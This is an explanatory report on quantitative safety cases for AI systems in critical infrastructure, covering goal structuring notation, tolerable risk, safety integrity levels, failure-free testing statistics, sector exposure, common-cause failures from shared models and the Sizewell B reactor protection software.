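# Quantitative safety assurance cases for AI systems in critical infrastructure

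## What an assurance case is and how safety is expressed in numbers

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants and railways, among others, write safety cases for regulators, who challenge them and decide whether the system may run. Many include numerical claims, such as that a protection system fails no more than once in ten thousand occasions when the plant needs it. Engineers developed the methods behind these numbers for components such as relays and valves, and later extended them to conventional software. The methods are poorly suited to machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than written rules.

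Power grids, railways and reactors all count as critical infrastructure. US law has defined the term since the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as systems and assets so vital that their loss would seriously weaken national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A 2013 presidential directive sorted them into 16 sectors. The White House replaced that directive in April 2024, according to *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* from CISA, the federal agency for critical infrastructure, but kept the 16 sectors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* (2025). The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities covers any asset, facility, equipment, network or system that is necessary for an essential service, across eleven sectors that include energy, transport, health, drinking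 water and digital infrastructure. A payment network qualifies under either definition, although its failure injures nobody directly. The safety numbers below mostly concern death and injury, so they cover only part of what makes infrastructure critical.

### Claim, argument and evidence

In an invented example, a pump fills a town's water tower. If a valve downstream slams shut while the pump runs, the pressure rises and the water main may burst and flood the pump hall. The designers add a trip, a small separate circuit that measures the pressure and cuts the pump's power above 10 bar. The valve fault happens once every two years on average, and the water company wants no more than one burst in a thousand years. The trip may then fail on at most 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of the occasions when it has to act, or one in 500. This is the trip's maximum allowed probability of failure on demand.

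The company claims that the pump station is acceptably safe, and its evidence might be a log of trip tests. An argument has to connect the two, because the log alone does not show that the station is safe. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, maintains a popular notation for drawing such arguments. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims that together establish an overall claim. Supporting claims may need further claims to support them, until the chain ends in evidence.

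In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) a rectangle holds a claim, which the notation calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, a short description of how the lower claims add up to the one above. A circle holds a "solution", which is a pointer to a piece of evidence. Assumptions go in ovals with the letter A, justifications in ovals with the letter J. Arrows with solid heads show support, and arrows with hollow heads attach context. Set out as text, the pump case looks like this:

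```
G1  GOAL  The pump station is acceptably safe
 |   ..> C1  CONTEXT     Normal operation at this site
 |
S1  STRATEGY  Argument over each hazard in turn
 |   ..> A1  ASSUMPTION  The hazard study found every credible hazard
 |
 +-- G2  GOAL  The main bursts at most once in 1,000 years
 |    |
 |    +-- G4  GOAL  The valve fault occurs at most once in 2 years
 |    |    +-- Sn1  SOLUTION  Ten years of maintenance records
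 |    |
 |    +-- G5  GOAL  The trip fails on at most 1 in 500 demands
 |         +-- Sn2  SOLUTION  Log of 1,500 failure-free trip tests
 |         +-- Sn3  SOLUTION  Failure analysis of sensor and relay
 |
 +-- G3  GOAL  Staff cannot touch live parts of the motor
           (hollow diamond: nobody has developed this branch yet)
```

In this notation, a goal must be a full statement that can be true or false, a solution must be a noun phrase, and no goal may support itself through a loop. An assumption needs no support, and it applies to everything beneath the element it is attached to. This makes A1 the most dangerous element in the pump case. If the hazard study overlooked dirty water flowing back into the main, G1 could be false even if every goal below S1 were true.

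SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The diagram does let a sceptical reader point to the particular box they doubt. The 2021 version added symbols for challenges, so a diagram can show a doubt such as "the tests covered only summer conditions" beside the claim it threatens. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. The diagram does not show how strongly the whole argument supports its top claim. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, point out that GSN leaves experts to judge how several pieces of evidence combine and what to do when they conflict. They and others have proposed ways to calculate the strength of support.

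### Risk, and how much of it people tolerate

Nobody can argue that a system is "acceptably safe" without first defining the term. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines the risk from each hazardous event as its frequency times its consequence, where the consequence is a range of possible outcomes. A burst water main, for example, might only wet the floor, or it might kill someone. If a main bursts once in a thousand years and one burst in 50 kills the station's operator, the operator's risk of death from this hazard is one in 50,000 a year.

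Whether that is low enough is a social decision. In Britain the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published its answer in 2001. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into an unacceptable region at the top, a broadly acceptable region at the bottom, and a tolerable region in between, where people put up with a risk for the sake of a benefit. The guideline boundaries, as yearly risks of death to an individual, are these:

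| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Accidents that kill many people at once have a separate criterion. HSE proposed to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. It also warned that the upper limits on individual risk "rarely bite", because hazards that exceed them also tend to provoke public concern, which often counts for more in the decision.

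Under British law, whoever creates a risk must reduce it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even if it is already below a set limit. Statutes often use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE considers to call for the same tests. The meaning comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* reproduces. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The test favours safety, because the owner may decline a measure only where there is "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

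The pump operator's risk of one in 50,000 a year falls in the tolerable region. A second pressure switch would reduce it for a few hundred pounds, and the water company would struggle to show that this cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It could more easily show this for rebuilding the hall, which would cost several million pounds. So a British safety case has to discuss the measures the designers rejected as well as the risk figure they reached.

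### Safety integrity levels

Once a company knows how reliable a protective function has to be, it usually expresses the requirement as a safety integrity level, or SIL. The bands come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems that first appeared in 1998 and now stands in its 2010 edition. It has one scale for functions that wait for an emergency and another for functions that work all the time, and Lundteigen sets them side by side:

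| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent demands, or continuous operation) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The pump trip, at 0.002, needs SIL 2. A level applies to one function, not a whole system, so the same station could have a SIL 2 pressure trip and a SIL 1 flood alarm. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out SIL 4 because they think nobody can build and run a function that reliable, while railway signalling depends on SIL 4 functions.

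Failure rates per hour are easier to picture when converted to years. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years. That is close to the strictest end of the SIL 4 band, 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is one failure in about 114,000 years of operation. The band extends to 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in about 11,400 years. The paper's example is the Copenhagen metro, where the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is SIL 4 and the vehicle door control is SIL 3.

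A SIL also governs how engineers work, and for software this matters more than the number does. Simple hardware fails mostly at random, at rates that people can measure. Software does not wear out, but a fault is present from the day someone introduces it and causes a failure whenever the inputs trigger it, as Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). Running two copies of the same program helps little, because both may fail together on the same inputs, which is called a common-cause failure. IEC 61508 therefore lists techniques for each level, with stricter rules for specification, programming and checking as the level rises.

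A software team that follows the SIL 3 list has good reason to think its program is better than one written casually, but it has not measured a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. ONR cites the nuclear standard IEC 61513 for the view that software reliability is usually a qualitative measure. ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on analysis of the design, with numbers in support. Testing is the most direct way to get such numbers.

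### Failure probability and confidence in it

The claim "at most one failure in 500 demands, with 95% confidence" contains two quantities that are both called probabilities and are easily confused. One in 500 is the upper limit on the chance that the trip fails when the valve slams shut, and 95% is how strongly the evidence supports that limit.

Let $p$ be the trip's true probability of failure on demand. The trip passes a single test with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is exactly at the limit of 0.002, the probability of 1,500 passes in a row is $0.998^{1500}$, or about 5%. If $p$ is higher, the probability is lower. So after such a run, either $p$ is below the limit or the trip has passed a series of tests that it had at most about a 5% chance of passing.

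To find the number of tests for any limit, set

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3.0$. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and because $\ln 0.01$ is about $-4.6$, the rule becomes $4.6/p$. The pump trip needs 1,500 failure-free tests for 95% confidence and 2,300 for 99%. Showing that the failure probability is ten times smaller requires ten times as many tests.

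The probability that the trip meets its limit depends on what one believed before the tests as well as on the results, so 95% confidence is not strictly the same as a 95% probability. Someone who began by treating every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely would arrive at a probability of almost exactly 95%, while someone with reason to distrust the manufacturer would arrive at a lower one.

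Under ONR's guide, supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 tests without a failure at 99% confidence, but only about 7,000 at 50%. The 50% level gives a "best estimate", which analysts may use in a risk model of a whole plant, but ONR wants 95% to 99% confidence for the safety case of the system itself. At 99% confidence, 7,000 tests without a failure support a failure probability of only about 6.6 × 10⁻⁴. A report that gives 10⁻⁴ without a confidence level could therefore be relying on either 7,000 tests or 46,000.

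If a test fails, ONR expects the developers to correct the fault and retest the revised version. The count of failure-free tests then starts again.

In practice, a test-based claim is most likely to go wrong in its assumptions. The tests have to be independent, with the system back in the same state before each. If the water company replays 150 pressure recordings ten times each through a digital trip, it has 150 tests, not 1,500, because the software will give the same answer every time. Those 150 tests support a claim of one failure in 50.

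The tests must also follow the operational profile, meaning that each kind of situation occurs as often in testing as in real use. If one real demand in ten comes in freezing weather but every test took place indoors, the tests provide no evidence about those demands, and the true failure probability could be as high as 0.1.

The system under test has to be the one in service, in the same configuration, and the test has to detect every failure. ONR says that building the "oracle", the means of judging whether a test passed, can be difficult. If the oracle misses half the failures, 1,500 apparent passes support a failure probability of one in 250.

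Statistical testing of this kind suits functions that act on demand. For a function that runs continuously, the same arithmetic gives a required test time of three divided by the failure rate. At 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, that is about 34,000 years, so testing alone cannot show that a function meets the top bands.

The valve's fault rate, which was also used to calculate the figure of one burst in a thousand years, is uncertain too, because it rests on only five faults in ten years of records. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as just over one fault a year. That alone would double the frequency of bursts, however well the trip did in its tests.

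### Why a neural network breaks the usual practice

Now suppose the company wants the trip to act before the pressure reaches 10 bar, by recognising the start of a surge from pressure, flow and motor vibration together. Nobody can write a rule for that, so the engineers train a neural network.

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. It takes sensor readings as numbers, multiplies each by a factor called a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple operation such as turning negative sums into zero. The outcome goes to the next layer, which repeats the process. The final number might stand for the likelihood of a surge. Even a small network can have thousands of weights, which are set by training rather than chosen by engineers. Training starts with random weights. It then runs recorded examples through the formula, measures the error in the answers, and shifts every weight slightly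 in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these steps many thousands of times. The engineers then usually freeze the weights, so the network always gives the same output for the same readings.

The difficulty is that a reviewer cannot trace a neural network's behaviour to its requirements, not that the network behaves randomly. In conventional safety software, a requirement such as "cut the power within 200 milliseconds when pressure exceeds 10 bar" can be traced to particular lines of code, and those lines to particular tests. Reviewers also trace each line back to a requirement to check that it has a reason to be there. A neural network's code consists of a few loops that multiply and add. Tracing these loops doesn't show when the network will cut the power, because the same loops could run a network that recognises cats. The behaviour depends on the weights, and no single weight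 corresponds to a requirement. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Rigorously following the technique lists in IEC 61508 therefore gives much less assurance about a neural network than about conventional software.

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of the standard as not permitting AI at all. She argues that a trained system's specification exists only implicitly, in the training data, so a reviewer has nothing exact to compare the system's behaviour with. The standard also expects software to be simple enough for people to verify in full and to respond predictably on every demand, and she doubts that trained systems can be shown to meet either expectation. For the most important class of nuclear safety system, ONR expects rigorous analysis of the source code as good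 practice, but source code is the wrong thing to analyse in a neural network.

Failure-free testing still applies to AI systems. The formula $3/p$ treats the system as a black box, so it works as well for weights as for code. But the safety case now depends more on this testing, because the accompanying analysis is weaker, and the formula's assumptions are harder to meet. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* observes that even high-performing models remain vulnerable to inputs unlike anything in their training data. An error in the operational profile therefore matters more. Retraining can also change every weight at once, so engineers can rarely argue that most of the system is unchanged, as they often can after a small patch to ordinary software. The railway paper reports that functions with high integrity levels do not currently use AI, for reasons of this kind.

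ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, and AI used to design safety functions. It is a technical report that offers guidance, not binding requirements. A more formal successor is being developed, but its volume of worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

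For the pump, the guarded arrangement looks the most attractive because it keeps the old 10-bar trip, with its traceable code and its 1,500 tests, while the network runs the pump and perhaps saves electricity. But the burst rate also depends on how often the pressure passes 10 bar. If the network's control decisions cause that ten times a year, where the valve used to cause it once in two years, the same trip with the same failure probability allows a burst every 50 years instead of every 1,000.

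## Which infrastructure sectors are most exposed

The damage a faulty AI system can do depends heavily on where an operator installs it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026) compares a bank with a utility. A failed model at the bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at the utility might leave a town without electricity or water. The comparison is a little unfair, because banks also run payment systems and utilities also use AI to answer the phone, so what the AI does matters as much as who owns it.

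### Advice, control and office work

Some AI systems control equipment directly, for example by setting a pump's speed or braking a train. Others give a forecast or recommendation to a person, who then decides. Back-office systems draft letters and handle customer queries, and their mistakes rarely affect the equipment.

Electricity companies mostly report using AI for advice or office work. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting, mentions forecasting weather and electricity use, and managing trees near power lines. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told the publication that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and early detection of equipment problems. Two other listed uses are closer to control because software can send signals straight to equipment: demand response, in which customers cut their consumption when the grid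 is short of power, and the pooling of small power sources.

An AI system that only advises an operator can still cause harm. Suppose a control-room tool recommends a dangerous switching action ten times a year, and the operator catches nine of the ten. After several years of mostly good advice, the operator checks less carefully and catches only five. Five dangerous actions a year then get through instead of one, although the tool has not changed. A safety case for an advisory system therefore needs evidence about the operator as well as the software.

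Adoption figures are of little help in judging which sectors are most exposed. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, a guide for grid operators from Idaho National Laboratory and the consultancy ScottMadden, cite data that 95% of organisations across sectors see little or no measurable return on their AI investments. That figure measures only returns, and a tool that earns nothing can still influence decisions in a control room.

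### Six factors and seven sectors

A sector's exposure depends on six factors. The first three are how much AI acts without a person, how severe a failure would be, and how quickly it would unfold, since a slow failure gives staff time to notice and respond. The fourth is whether a failure would cause other sectors to fail. The fifth is manual fallback, which limits the damage but weakens once staff stop practising or the company removes the old controls. The last is whether a regulator can demand an assurance case before the system goes into use, because a regulator who steps in later has to argue for switching off something people already rely on.

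Harm can spread quickly even when no single failure is dramatic. The loss of some water, health care and emergency systems could contribute to deaths on a large scale within 48 hours, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations* (2026). The report examines AI-powered cyberattacks, but losing water would affect a hospital in much the same way whatever the cause.

The ratings below are rough judgements based on how each sector works, not measurements. "High" always means more exposed, so a sector with good manual fallback is rated low in the manual fallback column.

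| Sector | Severity | Speed of harm | Other sectors depend on it | AI acts alone | Manual fallback lost | No approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | High: a long blackout cuts off heating and home medical equipment. | High: supply and demand must balance every second. | High: the other six all need power. | Medium: most reported uses advise, but demand response can act directly. | Medium: staff can switch lines by hand, but a spreading blackout outruns them. | High: New York's regulator began listing AI uses only in 2026. |
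| Water | High: contaminated water can sicken a whole town. | Medium: towers and tanks hold some hours of supply. | High: hospitals, fire crews and many power stations need water. | Unclear: New York first asked its water companies in September 2026. | Low: staff can usually run pumps and valves by hand. | High: regulators mainly check the water, not the control software. |
| Transport | High: one crash can kill hundreds. | High: a collision can follow an error within seconds. | Medium: shops and factories hold some stock. | High on roads: some taxis already run without a driver. | Medium: a train can stop and wait, but an aircraft in flight cannot. | Low in rail and aviation: authorities approve safety systems first. |
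| Telecoms | Medium: most harm is indirect. | High: an emergency call fails at once. | High: payments, dispatch and remote control need data links. | Unclear: networks reroute traffic automatically, with or without AI. | High: nobody can route internet traffic by hand. | High: regulators usually step in after an outage. |
| Finance | Low for safety: the losses are mostly money. | Medium: prices can crash in minutes, but physical harm takes longer. | High: every sector has to pay staff and suppliers. | High: fraud filters block payments without asking anyone. | Medium: cash covers small purchases, not transfers between banks. | Medium: supervisors approve some capital models, but few other uses. |
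| Health care | High: a wrong dose can kill, though usually one patient at a time. | Medium: harm takes minutes in intensive care, but months for a missed tumour. | Low: few other sectors stop when a hospital does. | Low: most diagnostic tools report to a clinician. | Medium: hospitals can go back to paper, slowly. | Medium: regulators review medical devices, but not office software. |
| Nuclear power | High: a large release can force a region to evacuate. | High: protection systems must act within seconds. | Low: a grid can normally absorb the loss of one plant. | Low: conventional equipment performs the shutdown. | Low: operators can shut a reactor down by hand. | Low: regulators examine the safety case first. |

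Electricity looks the most exposed. A nuclear power failure would have consequences at least as severe, but regulators see the safety case before a plant runs and have kept AI away from the most important functions. Telecommunications probably comes second, mainly because its failures disrupt other sectors. Water is harder to place without knowing how its operators use AI. It belongs near the top if they let AI set chemical doses unsupervised, but well below electricity if they use it only to schedule repairs. The same uncertainty makes the column on AI acting alone the weakest in the table. Counting companies that "use AI" would not improve it, because a chatbot and a pump controller would count the same.

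Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI and infrastructure also depend on each other, because AI needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. For example, if a tool that helps engineers restart the grid after a blackout runs in a data centre a hundred miles away, the blackout may also cut them off from the tool. A safety case that multiplies the chance of a blackout by the tool's ordinary failure rate would then far underestimate the risk of both happening together, because the two events are not independent.

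### What official assessments measured

The US government has tried to assess the same sectors, and did not get as far as a figure for risk. An executive order of October 2023 gave nine federal agencies 90 days to report on AI risks to the sectors they oversee. They produced 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared them with six basic steps of risk assessment. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the results were these:

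| Step | Assessments that completed it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 |
| Identify threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify countermeasures | 16 |
| Match countermeasures to risks | 0 |

Only one assessment estimated how likely any harm was, and none combined likelihood with severity, so the agencies could list countermeasures but not say which would reduce risk the most. GAO withheld the names of the sectors behind each finding because the material might be sensitive, so outsiders cannot use the audit to rank the sectors by exposure.

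Federal guidance divided AI risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or operation of AI. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise predicts that AI will bring operators new cyber threats as well as better tools for detecting them. The methods behind safety integrity levels suit design failures but work poorly for attacks. An attacker looks for rare inputs that make a system fail, so a low failure rate in ordinary use offers little protection.

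The Department of Homeland Security agreed to fix its guidance and issued a revised template in August 2024, but GAO found that the template still did not fully address likelihood. The department has since paused the 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure while the government reviews it, and cannot develop new sector assessments until that review ends. As of July 2026, it expected to finish fixing the guidance by 31 March 2027.

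Other official bodies have looked at narrower questions. RTO Insider reports that the Texas Reliability Entity, which oversees reliability on most of the Texas grid, added AI and large loads to its yearly risk assessment. The pairing suggests that the concern was at least partly about data centres' demand for power, which is a different problem from a model making bad decisions. In Britain, ONR examines safety cases plant by plant. The EU's AI Act legally classifies certain infrastructure uses as high-risk but gives no failure rates.

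### New York's inventory

New York State has started by asking its utilities what AI they use. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days, until 16 November, to describe every use of AI in their operations. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls this an audit, although it is closer to an inventory. Reports will follow twice a year, and companies must say whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

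The commission's concerns include invented answers, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", Utility Dive reports. Its chairman, Rory Christian, also said that some of the utilities' AI work had already benefited New Yorkers. The companies must also submit their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with widely accepted frameworks for governing AI. That comparison covers how a company manages AI in general, and a company with excellent procedures could still run a tool that fails too often.

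The commission defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. The definition covers both advice and control, so the same inventory could include a billing assistant and a valve controller. The inventories will be much more useful for safety if they record what equipment each system can operate and whether staff could manage without that system for a week.

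### When many operators buy from one supplier

An inventory of this kind could also show how many companies rely on the same model. Suppose two neighbouring utilities each use AI to predict which power lines will overload, and each tool fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both tools fail on the same day once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years.

Now suppose both utilities license the same model, and one failure in ten comes from the model itself and hits both at once. Reliability engineers describe this with the beta-factor model, where $p$ is each tool's failure probability and $\beta$ is the share of failures with a common cause:

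$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 \approx 10^{-4}.$$

Both tools now fail together about once in 27 years, a hundred times as often as before. A third utility with the same model would barely change the result, since the shared failures would affect all three. Neighbouring utilities normally help each other in an emergency, but they cannot if they are all in trouble on the same day.

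The common cause could be a bad update, a gap in the training data or an outage at the company that hosts the model. Pendleton and colleagues first raised the problem in January 2024 for cloud computing, where a handful of companies hold much of the information that daily life depends on. They see AI investment concentrating in a similar way. Kolasky, in *From Code to Concrete*, wants stress tests of the infrastructure that AI runs on, to make sure a failure in one component does not spread through the whole system.

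Shared models can also undermine safeguards inside a single company. A utility might buy a controller from one vendor and a runtime monitor, which checks the controller's outputs, from another. If both vendors built their products on the same general-purpose model, the monitor may miss the errors the controller makes. The safety case would then include two supposedly independent safeguards that provide little more protection than one, and the utility might have no way of knowing about the shared model unless the vendors disclose it.

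Concentration does have an advantage, because a supplier with many customers hears about more failures than any one operator would and can correct a fault for all of them. But corrections can also be faulty, and a faulty one reaches all of those customers at about the same time.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a run of technology failures hit large organisations within a week. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed worldwide on 11 November. Two days later, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. By 17 November, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had also had outages.

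According to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI and attributed its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. In an updated version, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) also report a cyberattack that breached an unclassified CIA system, but they do not tie it to the outages.

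AI tools had helped find serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the NSA's outage to this patching, saying that some systems had failed to restart properly afterwards. The NSA said only that the network went down during scheduled maintenance. Even on Clayton's account, patching caused the failures, and no AI system malfunctioned.

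The outages are poor evidence that AI makes infrastructure unsafe, but better evidence about software in general. Microsoft's defect went unnoticed for months until an upgrade exposed it, so a long run without failures had not shown that the system was sound under new conditions. An urgent alert about a widely used language makes thousands of organisations change their systems at once, so their failures can share a cause even if each runs its own servers. It is unknown whether such changes explain any outage besides the NSA's, and unrelated failures sometimes cluster by chance.

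### Safeguards before dependence, and the cost of waiting

Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators and governments should add safeguards now, before it becomes too difficult and expensive to fix problems or reverse course. Utilities began gradually connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect the same pattern with AI, but with higher stakes, because AI will gradually replace workers and leave fewer opportunities for people to step in. They also think now is a good time to act because investment in AI is high enough to cover the extra cost.

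At the pump station from the previous section, returning to manual control becomes harder and more expensive over time. In the first year after the neural network takes over, the company can switch back in an afternoon, because the old panel is still there and the operator knows how to use it. After ten years, the panel may be gone and the operator retired. The company would then have to buy equipment and train staff, perhaps while the network is misbehaving. Keeping the panel and holding a drill twice a year would have cost very little. These precautions make sense even if the network is safer than the operator was, because a flaw may come to light only after years of use.

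One argument against waiting to use AI in the electricity grid is that the grid is already under strain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking AI’s Grid Modernization Potential* describes a fragile system under pressure from rising demand and extreme weather, and says mature AI tools could help in the near term. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a technical report on electricity transmission and distribution, adds that data centres and changing consumer choices have made the grid less predictable than older planning methods assume. Energy Department officials say AI already helps them find weak points in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Modelling these dependencies could directly reduce the risk that a failure in one sector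 spreads to another.

Some of the enthusiasm comes from vendors. In E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient*, an executive at the software company OATI says that its products would get more capacity out of the grid by responding better to the weather. OATI had applied for part of a $1.9 billion federal grant programme for transmission. The benefits may still be real, but the company's financial interest is a reason to ask for measurements.

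How much harm a delay causes is an empirical question. Suppose a tool would prevent two deaths a year by shortening blackouts, and a safety review delays it by six months. On average, the delay leads to one additional death. The review breaks even if it removes a 1% chance of a failure that would kill 100 people, since that saves one life on average. If the chance is smaller or the failure less deadly, the company should have skipped the review. Settling this requires estimates of likelihood and harm, and GAO found these estimates missing from all 17 federal assessments.

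The case for waiting is much weaker for inspection software than for a system that opens breakers. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue for bounded autonomy, in which AI acts by itself only within set limits. They argue that AI copes with uncertainty that statistics can describe, but struggles when failures cascade in ways its designers never assumed. Bounded autonomy would let an operator get the routine benefits early, but it would leave the worst emergencies to people who seldom run the system themselves. The operator would therefore have to keep paying staff to practise work that the software does nearly all the time.

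## Reactor protection software at Sizewell B and the nuclear regulators' trials of AI

In the early 1990s, British nuclear regulators had to decide whether to approve a software-based protection system for Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast that started generating in 1995. Computers in the reactor's primary protection system monitor quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux, and trip the reactor (shut it down) if any leaves its safe range. A minister told Parliament that the computers would protect against all faults and that a second system without computers would cover the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989). A later ministerial answer said that the regulator would not let Nuclear Electric, the operator, use the software until the company had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

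The primary system has four channels, and any two of them together can trip the reactor. This arrangement tolerates a broken sensor or a failed circuit, but not a mistake in the 100,000 lines of software that all four channels share. The Independent reported a letter in which a group of software specialists called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of that length. They also saw gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, so some errors might remain. Brian Wichmann, the group's acting chairman, nevertheless thought Nuclear Electric had done a good job.

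### Good production and independent checking

The regulator wanted two strands of evidence, and its successor, ONR, still does. The first, production excellence, is evidence that the supplier built the system well, from the first specification to the on-site tests. For the second, independent confidence building, people outside the supplier's organisation examine the finished software, preferably with methods the supplier did not use.

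If the independent checkers find many faults, that is evidence that the production process was worse than the supplier claimed and that similar faults may remain elsewhere. ONR then expects the operator to correct the faults, re-examine the whole process, and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. Extra strength in either the production process or the independent checks can reduce what ONR asks of the other, but both have to be sound.

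The independent strand at Sizewell B included static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. If a program divides a pressure reading by a calibration factor, a tester will discover the danger only by happening to try a factor of zero, whereas static analysis can show from the code whether the factor could ever be zero. The analysts used MALPAS, a tool that traces how values move through a program and can compare the program with a mathematical specification. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) reported on the work. The reactor's computers run machine code rather than the source code that programmers write, and in 1992 D. J. Pavey and L. A. Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric published a paper on demonstrating that the contents of the memory chips were equivalent to the source code.

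The method is still in use. The engineering firm Atkins is to use MALPAS to check the protection software for Hinkley Point C, a new British plant. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* describes this as the biggest formal proof yet with MALPAS.

### The 5,000 simulated demands

Static analysis does not produce a failure probability. For that, engineers subjected the primary system to 5,000 simulated demands, meaning events that should make it trip the reactor. The aim was to support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, according to Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. If the system passes all 5,000, the upper limit $q$ on its failure probability at 99% confidence is the solution of

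$$(1-q)^{5000} = 0.01, \quad\text{so}\quad q = 1 - 0.01^{1/5000} \approx \frac{4.605}{5000} \approx 9.2 \times 10^{-4}.$$

This is just below 10⁻³, which takes about 4,600 tests to support. At 95% confidence, the same 5,000 tests would support about 6.0 × 10⁻⁴.

Reactor protection is unusually easy to test in this way. Staff normally reset the system after each trip, so every test can start from the same state. The correct response is also easy to determine, because every simulated event should end in a trip. But a system that tripped the reactor constantly would pass all 5,000 tests, so the figure covers only failures to trip, not needless shutdowns.

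Matching the tests to the operational profile is harder, since the worst accidents are so rare that nobody knows their frequencies well. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how much an error in the profile matters. If $n_i$ is the number of failure-free tests for each class of demand and $p_i$ is that class's true share of demands, a cautious limit at confidence $1-\alpha$ is

$$q \le \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

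The class of demands with the fewest tests relative to its true share determines the upper limit on the failure probability. In their example, 3,000 tests support a limit of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, but only six cover one rare class, which the engineers expect to make up 0.2% of demands. If that class actually makes up 10.2%, the exact limit is 40 times higher.

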